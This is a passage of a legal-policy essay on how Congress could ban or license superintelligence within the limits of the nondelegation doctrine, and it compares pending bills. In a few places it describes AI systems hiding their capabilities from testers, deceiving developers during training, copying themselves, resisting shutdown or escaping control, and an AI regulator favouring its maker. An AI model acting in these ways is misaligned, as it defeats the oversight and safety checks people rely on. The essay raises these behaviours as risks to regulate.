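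*Youngstown* and the need for an appropriation would limit a President as much as they do now. But if the Court also gave up the nondelegation doctrine, a single vague sentence from Congress could hand the President the whole decision. Anyone who wanted legislators to weigh the risks themselves would then have to persuade them to, because no court would require it.

The democratic argument for a vote would also survive, but it has to answer Levin, who defends agency action as a way to deal with urgent problems when Congress is deadlocked, as long as an ordinary reading of the law allows it. Delay lets the harm from pollution continue, but supporters of a vote can say that delaying superintelligence postpones its benefits and keeps the choice open, while building it may end the choice for good. That is a strong reason to make an agency wait for Congress before it gives companies permission,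 but it has little force while companies don't need permission.

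## What the nondelegation doctrine requires of a statute

Even if Congress grants a clear power over superintelligence, the nondelegation doctrine limits how much of the decision it may leave to someone else. No clause of the Constitution states this limit. Judges infer it from the Constitution's structure, as Whittingham explains in *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine*. In 1892 the Supreme Court called the rule against delegating legislative power "universally recognized" but upheld the delegation before it, and it has upheld nearly every delegation it has reviewed since.

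### The intelligible principle

Under the modern test, Congress does not give away its legislative power if it lays down "an intelligible principle" for the official to follow. The Supreme Court set this test in *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), a dispute over an import duty. In 1922 Congress set a duty of four cents a pound on barium dioxide, an industrial chemical, and let the President raise or lower such duties by up to 50% to offset differences in production costs between the United States and competing countries. President Coolidge raised the duty to six cents, and an importer sued. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for a unanimous Court, upheld the statute because it required the President to compare costs and let him change the duty only enough to equalize them.

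Seven years later the Court struck down two parts of the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law. One part let the President ban interstate shipments of oil pumped in excess of state quotas. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935), the Court found that Congress had given him no policy or criterion for deciding whether to do so. The other part let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, often drafted by the industries themselves. The Schechter brothers, who ran poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, were prosecuted under one of these codes. The government could point only to general aims such as rehabilitating industry, and in *Schechter Poultry* (1935) the Court ruled that these left the President almost unlimited power over the nation's trade.

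The Court has never struck down another statute for giving an agency or the President too little guidance. It has let agencies license broadcasters in the "public interest" and set "just and reasonable" gas prices. *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001) concerned limits on ozone and fine particles in the air. The Clean Air Act required EPA to set these limits at the level "requisite to protect the public health". Neither pollutant had a known safe level above zero, so the D.C. Circuit held that EPA had no principle for choosing one number over another. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Scalia read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor looser than necessary, and thought that was enough guidance.

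Scalia also wrote that the guidance Congress must give depends on the size of the power. Congress need say almost nothing about how EPA should decide which grain stores count as "country elevators", but it must give substantial guidance on air standards that affect the entire national economy. A power to permit superintelligence would be among the largest. Yet Scalia did not require Congress to say how much harm is too much, even for a rule that affected the whole country. Thomas agreed with the result but suggested that some decisions may be too significant to delegate even when the statute gives the agency a clear principle. That would be the best argument against any licensing power over superintelligence, but no other Justice joined him.

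### *Gundy* and a stricter test

The Court came close to replacing the test in 2019. In 2006, Congress required sex offenders to register and gave the Attorney General the authority to "specify the applicability" of this duty to people convicted before the law passed. Herman Gundy, one of those people, was convicted of failing to register after he moved to New York. Gundy argued that Congress had unconstitutionally let the Attorney General decide whether the law applied to him.

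Gundy lost by five votes to three. Kagan, writing for four Justices, read the law narrowly. Justia's case summary, *Gundy v. United States* (2019), reports her conclusion that the Attorney General had to apply the law to all earlier offenders as soon as feasible and could decide only how to do it. Alito supplied the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the Court's approach if a majority were willing. Kavanaugh had joined the Court too late to take part.

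Gorsuch (2019), in *Gundy v. United States*, dissented with Roberts and Thomas. He objected that the nation's chief prosecutor had received the power "to write his own criminal code" for half a million people. In his view, Congress may delegate in three ways:

1. Congress makes the policy decisions about private conduct and lets others fill in the details.
2. Congress writes the rule and makes its application depend on a fact that an official must find. In the 1892 case, for instance, the President could end duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and some other goods from a country once he found that it taxed American products unfairly.
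3. Congress gives the President or the courts responsibilities that are not legislative, such as some decisions in foreign affairs that the Constitution already lets the President make.

To apply the test, Gorsuch would ask whether Congress had told the official which facts to consider and what criteria to measure them against. Above all, he would ask whether Congress or the official had made the policy judgments. He believes Taft meant "intelligible principle" to summarize these older rules. The barium dioxide duty supports this reading, since Congress had set the rate, the limits and the facts that could change the rate.

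### *FCC v. Consumers' Research*

The next important challenge concerned a charge on phone bills. In 1996 Congress required companies that carry interstate calls to pay into what is now the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no rate or maximum, but told the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" to support the programmes. Every quarter the FCC divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected interstate and international revenue. Each company pays that percentage of its own revenue and may pass the cost to its customers.

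The rate for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2%. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit group, asked the FCC to set it at zero, then sued with a phone company and several customers. The full Fifth Circuit ruled for them in 2024. It doubted that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance and that the FCC could rely on a private company to estimate the fund's costs. Without deciding either point, it held that the two arrangements together violated the Constitution.

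On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court (2025) reversed by six votes to three. Kagan wrote for the majority, joined by Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh, Barrett and Jackson, and asked whether Congress had made clear both the general policy the FCC must pursue and the boundaries of its power. The challengers argued that "sufficient" set only a minimum, so the FCC could collect as much as it liked. Kagan answered that the word sets a maximum too. She wrote that if you asked a friend to order sufficient food for five people and 500 boxes of pizza arrived, you would not think he had followed instructions.

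Limiting the money to what was sufficient for universal service would mean nothing if the FCC could define universal service however it wished. But Congress had named the people the fund should help. It had also listed criteria for the services, which Kagan read as requirements. The services had to be affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already in use by most households. Congress had described universal service as "evolving", which she accepted because the FCC would have to apply the same criteria to each new technology. This part of her opinion would help the drafters of an AI statute, who cannot know what systems a regulator will face in ten years.

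The challengers also wanted a special rule for taxes, under which Congress would have to set a rate or a maximum. Kagan replied that a number may not restrain anyone. Under their rule, Congress could let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, far more than the programmes could cost, but could not rely on wording that limited the amount without a number.

Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, dissented. He considered the payments a tax, and found no case in which the Court had let an agency impose a domestic tax without a rate set by Congress. The rate had risen from less than 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025, although Congress had not changed the law. He conceded that part of the rise came from shrinking revenue from long-distance calls, but by his figures the fund's spending had also nearly doubled after adjusting for inflation. Kagan began her comparison a year later, when all the programmes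 were running, and found that the companies' payments had grown only from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars.

Gorsuch had a stronger argument about the text. Congress had told the FCC to "consider" the criteria for choosing services, and for nearly two decades the FCC had said it need not satisfy all of them. Kagan read them as compulsory, and he accused her of rewriting the statute to save it. His reading fits the words better, but hers leaves the FCC with less discretion than it had claimed. The majority did not decide whether two other provisions, on "advanced" and "additional" services for schools, libraries and health care providers, were constitutional, so someone can still challenge them.

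A Harvard Law Review note, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, describes Kagan's method as a way to enforce the nondelegation doctrine indirectly, and points out that she had done much the same in *Gundy*. A judge uneasy about a statute granting broad power over superintelligence could likewise read the statute narrowly and leave it in force.

Gorsuch's stricter test has less support now than in 2019, when it seemed close to winning a majority. Roberts, who had joined his dissent in *Gundy*, joined Kagan's opinion in 2025, as did Kavanaugh and Barrett. Notice & Comment's *What FCC v. Consumers’ Research Means for the Future* suggests that *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine have already met most of the majority's concerns about broad delegations. If the Court tightens the test, the article predicts that it will demand more guidance for larger powers, as *Whitman* already allows. That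 change would affect a statute on superintelligence more than almost any other.

Kavanaugh gave similar reasons and would leave the doctrine an even smaller role in national security. He was more worried about agencies whose heads the President cannot dismiss, and suggested that they might have to get Congress's approval for their rules. The Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* let the President dismiss such officials, which removed most of the reason for that idea.

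The two tests may give different results. In 2025, Gorsuch did not apply his own because the challengers had told the Court that it did not need to go that far. He argued only that the universal service law failed the existing test.

### Four ways to write the clause

Suppose Congress bans superintelligence and lets the Secretary of Commerce make exceptions. The exception could take any of these forms:

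| Clause | Under the intelligible principle test | Under Gorsuch's *Gundy* test |
|---|---|---|
| **Public interest:** "The Secretary may permit superintelligence in the public interest." | Doubtful alone, but probably valid within a detailed AI statute | Invalid |
| **Factors:** "The Secretary may permit superintelligence after considering its benefits, its dangers and its effect on employment." | Probably valid | Invalid |
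| **Adequate safety:** "The Secretary may permit a superintelligent system only if he finds that it adequately protects public safety." | Valid | Probably invalid |
| **Defined finding:** "The Secretary may permit a superintelligent system only if he finds that its developer can shut it down at any time, that it cannot copy itself to outside computers, and that it will not help users make weapons of mass destruction. For each finding he must consider test results, the developer's security and past incidents." | Valid | Probably valid |

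The results differ most for the factors clause and the adequate safety clause. A court following current law would probably uphold both, while Gorsuch would have reason to reject them.

The public interest clause resembles the one for broadcasting licences, which the Court upheld because the rest of that statute gave the words a meaning. Kagan repeated in 2025 that "public interest" in a regulatory law takes its meaning from the law's purposes and does not refer to the general welfare. In a long statute about preventing AI disasters, a judge could read the clause to allow only safe systems. In a statute of one or two sentences, the judge would have nothing to draw on, and the clause would look much like the oil provision the Court struck down in 1935.

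Under Gorsuch's test, the clause fails either way because the Secretary decides what the public interest is. The government might point to the 1790 law on licences to trade with Native American tribes, which Kavanaugh cited in 2025 as an early example of broad delegation. Gorsuch answered several of Kavanaugh's examples but did not mention this one. He might say the law belonged to foreign affairs, since the United States then dealt with the tribes largely by treaty.

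The factors clause gives the Secretary more to consider but does not tell him what to decide. He could lawfully approve a system because it would cure diseases or refuse it because it would put millions out of work. Current law tolerates that kind of balancing, and Kagan wrote that officials may exercise a degree of policy judgment. But Gorsuch wrote that weighing the FCC's competing criteria was like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Congress had at least chosen the purposes the FCC was spending money on, whereas under the factors clause it would not have said whether it wanted superintelligence at all. A judge who took *Whitman*'s sliding scale seriously could strike the clause down without adopting Gorsuch's test.

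The adequate safety clause resembles laws already in force, such as the air pollution standard in *Whitman* and the Atomic Energy Act's requirement that reactors give the public "adequate protection". Congress would have decided that safety comes first, so the Secretary could not approve a dangerous system for its economic benefits. But Congress would not have decided how much danger is acceptable. Some scientists would accept a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe in return for great benefits, and others would not accept one in a million. Gorsuch could fairly call that choice the most important policy judgment of all, while a defender of the clause could call it a detail for experts.

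In the defined finding clause, Congress names the dangers and makes permission depend on facts, which Gorsuch's second category allows. The Secretary would still choose the tests, but that looks like a detail. The facts, however, are harder to establish than in the 1892 case, where the President had to look at other countries' existing import duties. Before training, the Secretary would have to predict the behavior of a system that nobody had built. Testing the finished system might not resolve the uncertainty either, since a system that outperforms its examiners could hide what it can do. If the evidence leaves a wide range of possible answers, the Secretary's choice among them is partly a judgment about how much risk to take, and the clause begins to resemble the adequate safety clause.

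A company that the Secretary had turned down could challenge the exception, but striking it down would not necessarily help those who want caution. If the court struck down the exception but kept the ban, only Congress could permit superintelligence. If the court decided that Congress would not have wanted the ban without the exception, it would strike down both, and anyone could build superintelligence. Judges usually keep the rest of a law when it can work alone, and Congress can make this more likely by stating in the law that the ban should survive without the exception.

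### How little Congress could decide

Under current law, one sentence in a statute could be enough. The adequate safety clause names superintelligence, so it would satisfy both the major questions doctrine and the intelligible principle test. Congress could add it to a thousand-page defence bill, and judges would not ask whether members had debated it or even noticed it. So the doctrines could require a vote before an agency lifts a ban, but they would not require Congress to weigh the benefits against the danger.

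Gorsuch pointed out this weakness in 2025, writing that "No canon of construction can bar the way" when Congress clearly hands over its power. Legislators have an incentive to do that with superintelligence, since they could take credit for any new medicines and blame the Secretary for any disaster.

Gorsuch argued that even a very high limit on the phone charge would help, because each member of Congress would have to explain the number to voters. The same might be true of a maximum acceptable risk for superintelligence. A member who had voted to allow a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe would have to defend that figure, while one who had voted for "adequate" safety could let each voter imagine a different one. But Kagan's objection applies here too. A number might not restrain the regulator, because nobody can yet measure the risk reliably and the Secretary could approve almost any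 system by choosing a favourable estimate.

### Private auditors and standards bodies

Congress might want private experts to do some of the work, because few officials can test an advanced model. Courts review such arrangements under a separate rule called the private nondelegation doctrine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. It objected that the law gave power to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of others. Congress then let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices that a government agency could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that system in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), because the agency made the decision.

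The Court upheld the role of the fund's private administrator in 2025 for the same reason. The administrator estimates the fund's costs, but it may not make policy, and the FCC can revise its figures before setting the rate. The challengers complained that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the figures. Kagan replied that the test is whether the private party's recommendation needs the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". Jackson, who joined her opinion, doubted that a separate rule against private delegation exists, since she saw no support for it in the text of the Constitution.

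An AI regulator could therefore rely heavily on private auditors. The Secretary could require a developer to hire an auditor, then read the auditor's report and decide whether to allow the training. The arrangement would be harder to defend if the auditor's certificate itself made the training lawful, especially if the developer had chosen and paid the auditor. Under Kagan's reasoning, though, the Secretary could lawfully approve every system an auditor recommended without examining any of them, so the doctrine gives little assurance that the official who grants permission has checked anything.

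Technical standards raise the same problem. When an agency studies a private body's standard and adopts it as a rule, the agency makes the decision itself. But if Congress ordered developers to follow whatever standards that body published in the future, the body would be writing law, and companies with seats on its committees could loosen the rules for themselves.

A dispute about horse racing shows how much an agency's control over a private group can matter. In 2020 Congress gave a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing safety and anti-doping rules under the FTC's supervision. The Fifth Circuit ruled against this arrangement in 2022 because the FTC could not change the rules, and within weeks Congress gave the FTC that power. Appeals courts then disagreed about whether the Authority could also enforce the rules. On 30 June 2025 the Supreme Court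 sent the cases back to the lower courts without settling the question, telling them to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*, according to Notice & Comment. A statute that gave auditors power to punish developers would be riskier than one that only let them inspect and report.

### Leaving the decision to an AI system

A regulator might also want to use AI to judge AI. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that an agency could use machine learning to make decisions without violating the nondelegation doctrine, because programmers must give such a system a precisely stated goal. That goal can be more specific than the guidance in many statutes. They also thought that an algorithm lacks the private interests that troubled the Court in *Carter Coal*.

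Both arguments are weaker for current models. These models take instructions in ordinary language, so one told by the Secretary to approve "adequately safe" systems would have to interpret those words much as an official would. A model might also favour the company that trained it, or a system like itself. It would be legally safer to treat the model as an adviser, like the fund's administrator, whose recommendations have no effect until an official accepts them. But an official who cannot follow the model's reasoning has little basis for rejecting its advice, and under *Consumers' Research* his approval would still count.

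## How Congress could decide the principle and leave the details to a regulator

Congress can decide for itself whether anyone may build superintelligence, and on what conditions, by passing an authorizing statute. The drafters would have to define superintelligence, ban building it, choose who may lift the ban, and specify what a regulator may do. Congress made similar choices about atomic energy before any American company had built a nuclear power station.

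### The atomic energy precedent

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, gave it ownership of all fissionable material in the country, and forbade anyone else to use atomic energy without a licence. When the Commission thought that a peaceful use had become practical, it had to write a report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects, which the President sent to Congress. The Commission could not license that use until Congress had been in session for 90 days after receiving the report. Congress did not have to vote, but it had time to pass a law if it objected.

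In 1954 Congress decided that private companies could own and run reactors, and left almost everything else to the Commission. The Commission had to refuse any licence that it considered "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. Otherwise it could set whatever standards it thought necessary or desirable. Congress did not specify a type of reactor or a minimum distance from cities.

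In *Siegel v. AEC* (1968), an opponent of two reactors on the Florida coast argued that the Atomic Energy Commission had to consider whether a foreign enemy might attack them. The Commission had decided that companies need not design reactors to withstand such attacks, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision. The court called the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 "virtually unique" in giving an agency such broad responsibility with so few instructions. The Commission's lawyers have cited the phrase ever since, but it should also worry anyone drafting an AI statute, because if this breadth was exceptional, judges will not assume that Congress meant to give an AI regulator as much authority unless the text says so clearly.

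The second decision, *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), concerned the procedures the Commission had used to assess nuclear waste. The D.C. Circuit had found them inadequate, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Rehnquist wrote that nuclear energy might or might not prove cheap and safe, but "Congress has made a choice to at least try nuclear energy". Opponents had to take the basic question to Congress or the state legislatures. When the dispute returned in 1983, the Court upheld the regulator's assumption that buried waste would not leak, and said that judges should generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes such scientific predictions.

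If Congress voted for superintelligence, courts would probably also treat the basic choice as settled and rarely second-guess the regulator's view of whether a particular system was safe. Congress should put any limit it cares about in the statute, because it cannot expect judges to supply one later.

A limit written into a statute may fail if the regulator can avoid it. Under the 1954 Act, the Commission could issue ordinary commercial licences only after finding in writing that a type of reactor had practical value. It never made that finding, and instead licensed power stations as research and development until Congress dropped the requirement in 1970. An exemption for research would be an even larger loophole in an AI statute, because a company can plausibly describe almost any training run as research.

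Reactors also differ from AI systems in when they become dangerous. In 1956 the Commission let a company start building an experimental reactor near Detroit although its own safety advisers had doubts about the design. Unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled against them seven to two because the Commission still had to find the reactor safe before it ran. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, warned that the money already spent would put pressure on the Commission to approve it. The reactor partly melted down in 1966 but did not harm the public. This two-stage approach made some sense for reactors, which pose no nuclear danger until they have fuel. A superintelligent system might be able to copy itself or deceive its developers during training, so the decisive safety finding has to come before training starts.

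### Defining superintelligence

The definition determines which projects need permission, and small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Sanders and Casar's first summary, on 3 September 2026, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a "broad range" of domains or tasks. By 23 September they had changed this to systems that exceed human performance across "most domains", according to their announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A prosecutor could have argued that the earlier wording already covered products on sale, since frontier models match people at a broad range of tasks. The later wording is much less likely to cover them.

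"Most domains" is still vague because it does not identify which domains count, or whether the system must beat an average person or the best expert. That could be a constitutional problem, because a criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law that left judges to guess which crimes it covered. According to Tom's Guide, the Sanders and Casar bill reserves its prison sentences for reckless violations, which reduces the danger. Congress could reduce it further by having the regulator publish tests and rule in advance on whether a planned system would meet the definition.

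The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938), from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, defines superintelligence differently. It covers a system that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all of the listed characteristics (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). These include working alone for long periods, matching or exceeding human cognition across most domains, and potentially modifying itself to get around human control (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*). The phrase about easy modification is useful in any statute, because a company could otherwise train a superintelligent system and avoid the definition by switching off one ability. Requiring every characteristic would be risky in a ban, since a system that outperformed every expert but could not modify itself would be legal. The requirement does less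 harm in this bill, which orders a study of superintelligence and does not forbid it.

A threshold based on computing power is much easier to apply, because a developer knows before a training run starts roughly how many operations it will take. The Sanders and Casar bill regulates systems trained on at least 10^25 operations as "advanced AI", and Hawley and Blumenthal use 10^26. But the number measures the size of the training run, and better methods let developers build more capable systems with fewer operations. A threshold therefore works well as a trigger for reporting and inspections but badly as the definition of superintelligence.

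Someone also has to update the threshold. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of advanced AI, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket. Congress used a lighter check in 1954, when it let the Commission add a substance to its list of restricted nuclear materials if it made certain findings, got the President's written consent and gave Congress 30 days' notice. An AI statute could combine these methods by letting the regulator bring more systems under its control after notifying Congress, but requiring a vote of Congress before removing any.

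### Forbidding it by default

The ban is the most important sentence in the statute, because a company needs no permission to do what is already lawful. The ban also has to cover the right acts. The Sanders and Casar ban covers developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill restricts deployment, so a company could train a superintelligent system and keep it, as long as it cooperated with the government's evaluators.

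A ban on developing superintelligence is hard to enforce in time, because a company may not know what a training run will produce. The bill from Sanders and Casar would also ban systems that show what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Common Dreams reports that Casar said the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input.

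These warning signs would let the regulator step in before a system met the full definition, but deception is a poor one unless the bill or the regulator defines it narrowly. Researchers have already found frontier models deceiving people in tests, so a literal reading of the term could ban much of the industry's current work. A safer rule would require a company to stop and report when its tests reached a published warning level, and reserve the criminal penalties for companies that continued.

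The ban also needs a clear end, or a clear statement that it has none. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026, title page). That seems to require a further vote, but people could disagree about whether a later law met the condition. If Congress passed a modest law on chatbots, for example, a construction company could claim that the moratorium was over.

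A ban that lasts until an official makes a finding can become almost permanent. In 1976 California barred new nuclear power stations until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of the waste permanently. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, and the commission has still not made the finding. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence might welcome that result, but those who want the technology once it is safe should describe a finding that an official could realistically make.

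Congress should be most careful with expiry dates. Its 1994 ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, and the weapons became legal again. If a ban on superintelligence expired the same way, legislators could allow superintelligence by doing nothing. It is much safer to put an expiry date on a permission, because the ban would apply again when the permission ended.

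### An agency's finding or a further Act

Congress can let a regulator lift the ban by making a finding, or keep the decision for itself by requiring another Act. A regulator can study evidence that few legislators would understand and act without waiting for a floor vote. But courts would probably defer to its scientific predictions, as they did on nuclear waste, and the President can replace an official whose finding he or she dislikes. Requiring another Act takes longer and makes members of Congress answer for the result.

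A flat ban already has this effect, because only Congress can change it. The statute can add a fast-track procedure, like the one the Cato Institute article proposed, to bring a particular system to a vote within a fixed number of days. However, either chamber can avoid that deadline by changing its own rules.

Congress cannot give the decision to one chamber or a committee. Jagdish Chadha came from Kenya as a student and overstayed his visa. An immigration judge let him remain, but the law allowed either chamber of Congress to reverse such decisions, and in 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five others. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down that power by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress, which is lawmaking and so must pass both chambers and go to the President. Two weeks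 later, the Court also rejected a veto that both chambers had exercised without the President.

Justice Byron White noted in dissent that Congress had put legislative vetoes in nearly 200 statutes, and argued that they let it delegate power without losing control of it. His concern applies strongly to superintelligence, but under the majority's rule Congress clearly could not make a licence depend on the Senate Commerce Committee's agreement, because the committee would then be changing the company's legal rights. For the same reason, Congress could not let the House alone cancel a licence.

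A joint resolution avoids the problem with legislative vetoes because it passes both chambers and goes to the President, like a bill. In 1984 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, suggested replacing those vetoes with laws, passed by a quick vote, that confirmed an agency's action. Congress could instead let a permission take effect unless it passes a resolution against it, but the President can veto that resolution, and opponents then need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. If a permission needs a resolution in its favour, it fails when Congress does nothing, so only this design amounts to requiring a vote.

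Congress has held such votes on technical subjects. The amended Atomic Energy Act requires congressional approval before the United States can share civilian nuclear technology with countries that do not meet certain conditions. India did not meet them because it kept some nuclear sites closed to international inspectors. In 2008 the House approved an agreement with India by 298 to 117, and the Senate by 86 to 13. In 2002 Congress approved the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site by joint resolution over Nevada's objection, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still had to decide whether the repository met its safety standards. A statute on superintelligence could divide decisions between Congress and a regulator in the same way.

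Congress can also respond quickly when a court strikes down a permission. In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit blocked the trans-Alaska oil pipeline because the Interior Secretary had approved a construction corridor wider than a 1920 law allowed. Arab states cut off oil to the United States that October, and in November Congress ordered officials to approve the pipeline. It also barred most further environmental lawsuits against the pipeline, after the Vice President broke a tie in the Senate. Opponents of superintelligence might likewise win in court because Congress had not approved it, and Congress might then approve it within a year and remove safeguards they had before.

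### Refusing to consider applications

Congress can also withhold permission by refusing to fund the process for granting it. Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people in the United States must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration. The trial can usually begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless it objects. Since December 2015, Congress has included a clause, or rider, in its annual spending laws to stop trials that would use embryos with heritable genetic changes. The agency may not spend money to acknowledge such an application, and the law treats the application as never received.

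The rider needs its second half because, if Congress had only cut off the money, the agency could not have paid staff to object, and a trial might have become lawful after 30 days. A rider on superintelligence would need similar wording wherever the regulator's failure to object could count as approval.

Such a rider works only if the law already requires permission, so today it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. If Congress banned superintelligence with an exception, a rider could close the exception for a year at a time without amending the statute. Legislators would have to agree to the rider again each year. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the embryo clause out of its draft, and the full committee restored it within weeks. A permanent ban is more secure because it stays in force until legislators repeal it.

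### Which powers the regulator needs

Even if Congress keeps the decision about superintelligence, somebody has to regulate the models that come close to it. The statute should name each power that a company might challenge, because courts applying the major questions doctrine may reject a major power that a regulator bases on general words. These powers include refusing a licence, stopping a training run that has already begun, and requiring reports from the cloud companies that rent out computing power.

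Congress could let the regulator's inspectors obtain warrants on a standard easier to meet than the one for criminal searches. The Supreme Court accepted such a standard in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), where it sided with an Idaho electrical and plumbing contractor who had turned away a workplace safety inspector for lacking a warrant. The Court makes exceptions to the warrant requirement for a few closely regulated industries, but AI has no history of close regulation.

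Congress should decide the principle, which is the set of dangers the statute addresses. The regulator can reasonably decide how to test whether a system resists being shut down, how to protect its weights from theft, and how much computing power triggers an inspection. Because those answers may change several times a year, Congress could let the regulator issue temporary orders immediately, as long as the regulator published its reasons and the orders expired unless it confirmed them after hearing objections.

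Congress should also avoid giving the regulator the job of promoting AI. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics thought it neglected safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission and gave its licensing work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commerce Department, which exists to help American business, would have a similar conflict of interest as an AI regulator.

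### An independent regulator after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect regulators from political pressure by limiting the President's power to dismiss their leaders. Members of the Federal Trade Commission served fixed terms, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without accusing her of any of these. She sued, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Court ended such protection for the heads of expert agencies.

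A bipartisan AI commission with fixed terms might therefore look independent, but the President could dismiss any member who voted against a licence. The Court suggested in 2025 that the Federal Reserve is a special case, partly because it descends from the early national banks, a history an AI regulator would not share. Congress also cannot give the power to an official it controls. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that Congress could not let the Comptroller General, whom it can remove, order cuts in executive spending.

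Congress can still control what the official must do before acting. It can require a published finding based on stated evidence, so that a new appointee who approved a system his predecessor had rejected would have to explain what had changed. It can also let only a Senate-confirmed official sign the finding, so that a President could not install a temporary replacement to do it. These rules make a political decision slower and more visible, but they do not prevent one. After *Slaughter*, the only reliable way to stop a President from approving superintelligence by replacing officials is to require a further Act of Congress.

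Even that does not make a President enforce the ban. Trump put off enforcing the TikTok law, and his Attorney General assured companies that they would face no penalties for helping the app. But federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, and Congress could allow more, so a company that broke a superintelligence ban under one President might be prosecuted under the next. Since a President can also pardon federal crimes, Congress would be wise to let injured people sue violators too.

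### Emergencies and review

A regulator may need to act within hours if a system starts to escape its developer's control. The Sanders and Casar bill would let the new department order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. Such an order should take effect immediately, with a hearing soon afterwards, because a short, mistaken stop costs a company money but can be reversed.

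An emergency power to permit superintelligence is much more dangerous, because a President could cite Chinese progress at almost any time and the result might be irreversible. The 1954 Act is a better model, because it lets the Commission suspend reactor licences on emergency grounds only when Congress, not the President, has declared a war or national emergency. Congress can act fast in a real crisis, as it did when it authorized force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it can debate secret information in closed session. But acting that fast is also risky, since Presidents relied on the 2001 authorization for two decades against groups that did not exist when it passed.

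Ordinary judicial review should be quick too. Under the TikTok law, challenges went straight to the D.C. Circuit, and the Supreme Court ruled within nine months of enactment. An AI statute could use the same route and forbid training to start until the court had ruled. It could also give people such as competitors and neighbours an explicit right to sue. Any permission should expire after a year or two, so that the developer has to show that its evidence still holds.

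### Two bills in Congress

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and it later received the numbers S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, according to Landes. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates the introduction to 3 September, but the sponsors only announced "forthcoming legislation" that day, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee.

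| | Sanders and Casar | Hawley and Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence** | Permanent ban | No ban; the Energy Department assesses how likely it is and proposes options |
| **Advanced AI** | At least 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| **Before training** | A pause, then a charter and a plan sent to the regulator | No approval needed |
| **Before release** | Approval by the regulator | Participation in a testing programme |
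| **Regulator** | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The Energy Department |
| **Left for Congress** | Any change to the ban | A permanent framework, and any new definition of advanced AI |

The Sanders and Casar bill sets the principle and delegates much of the detail. Once the pause ends, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from a new department, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The bill states the licensing power clearly enough to satisfy the major questions doctrine, and a duty to ensure safe and secure development is probably an intelligible principle under current law.

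The bill's weak point is the border between the two categories. The department could license a system that others considered superintelligent by classifying it as merely advanced. A President who favoured superintelligence and could dismiss the department's head would have a strong reason to push for that classification. The bill would be stronger if it required the department to publish each classification with its reasons and let a court review it.

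The pause has a similar problem. According to Stan, it ends when the department has a full staff and has set clear rules. A President could end it early by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. Congress would do better to list the rules that the department must finish before the pause ends and give it a deadline.

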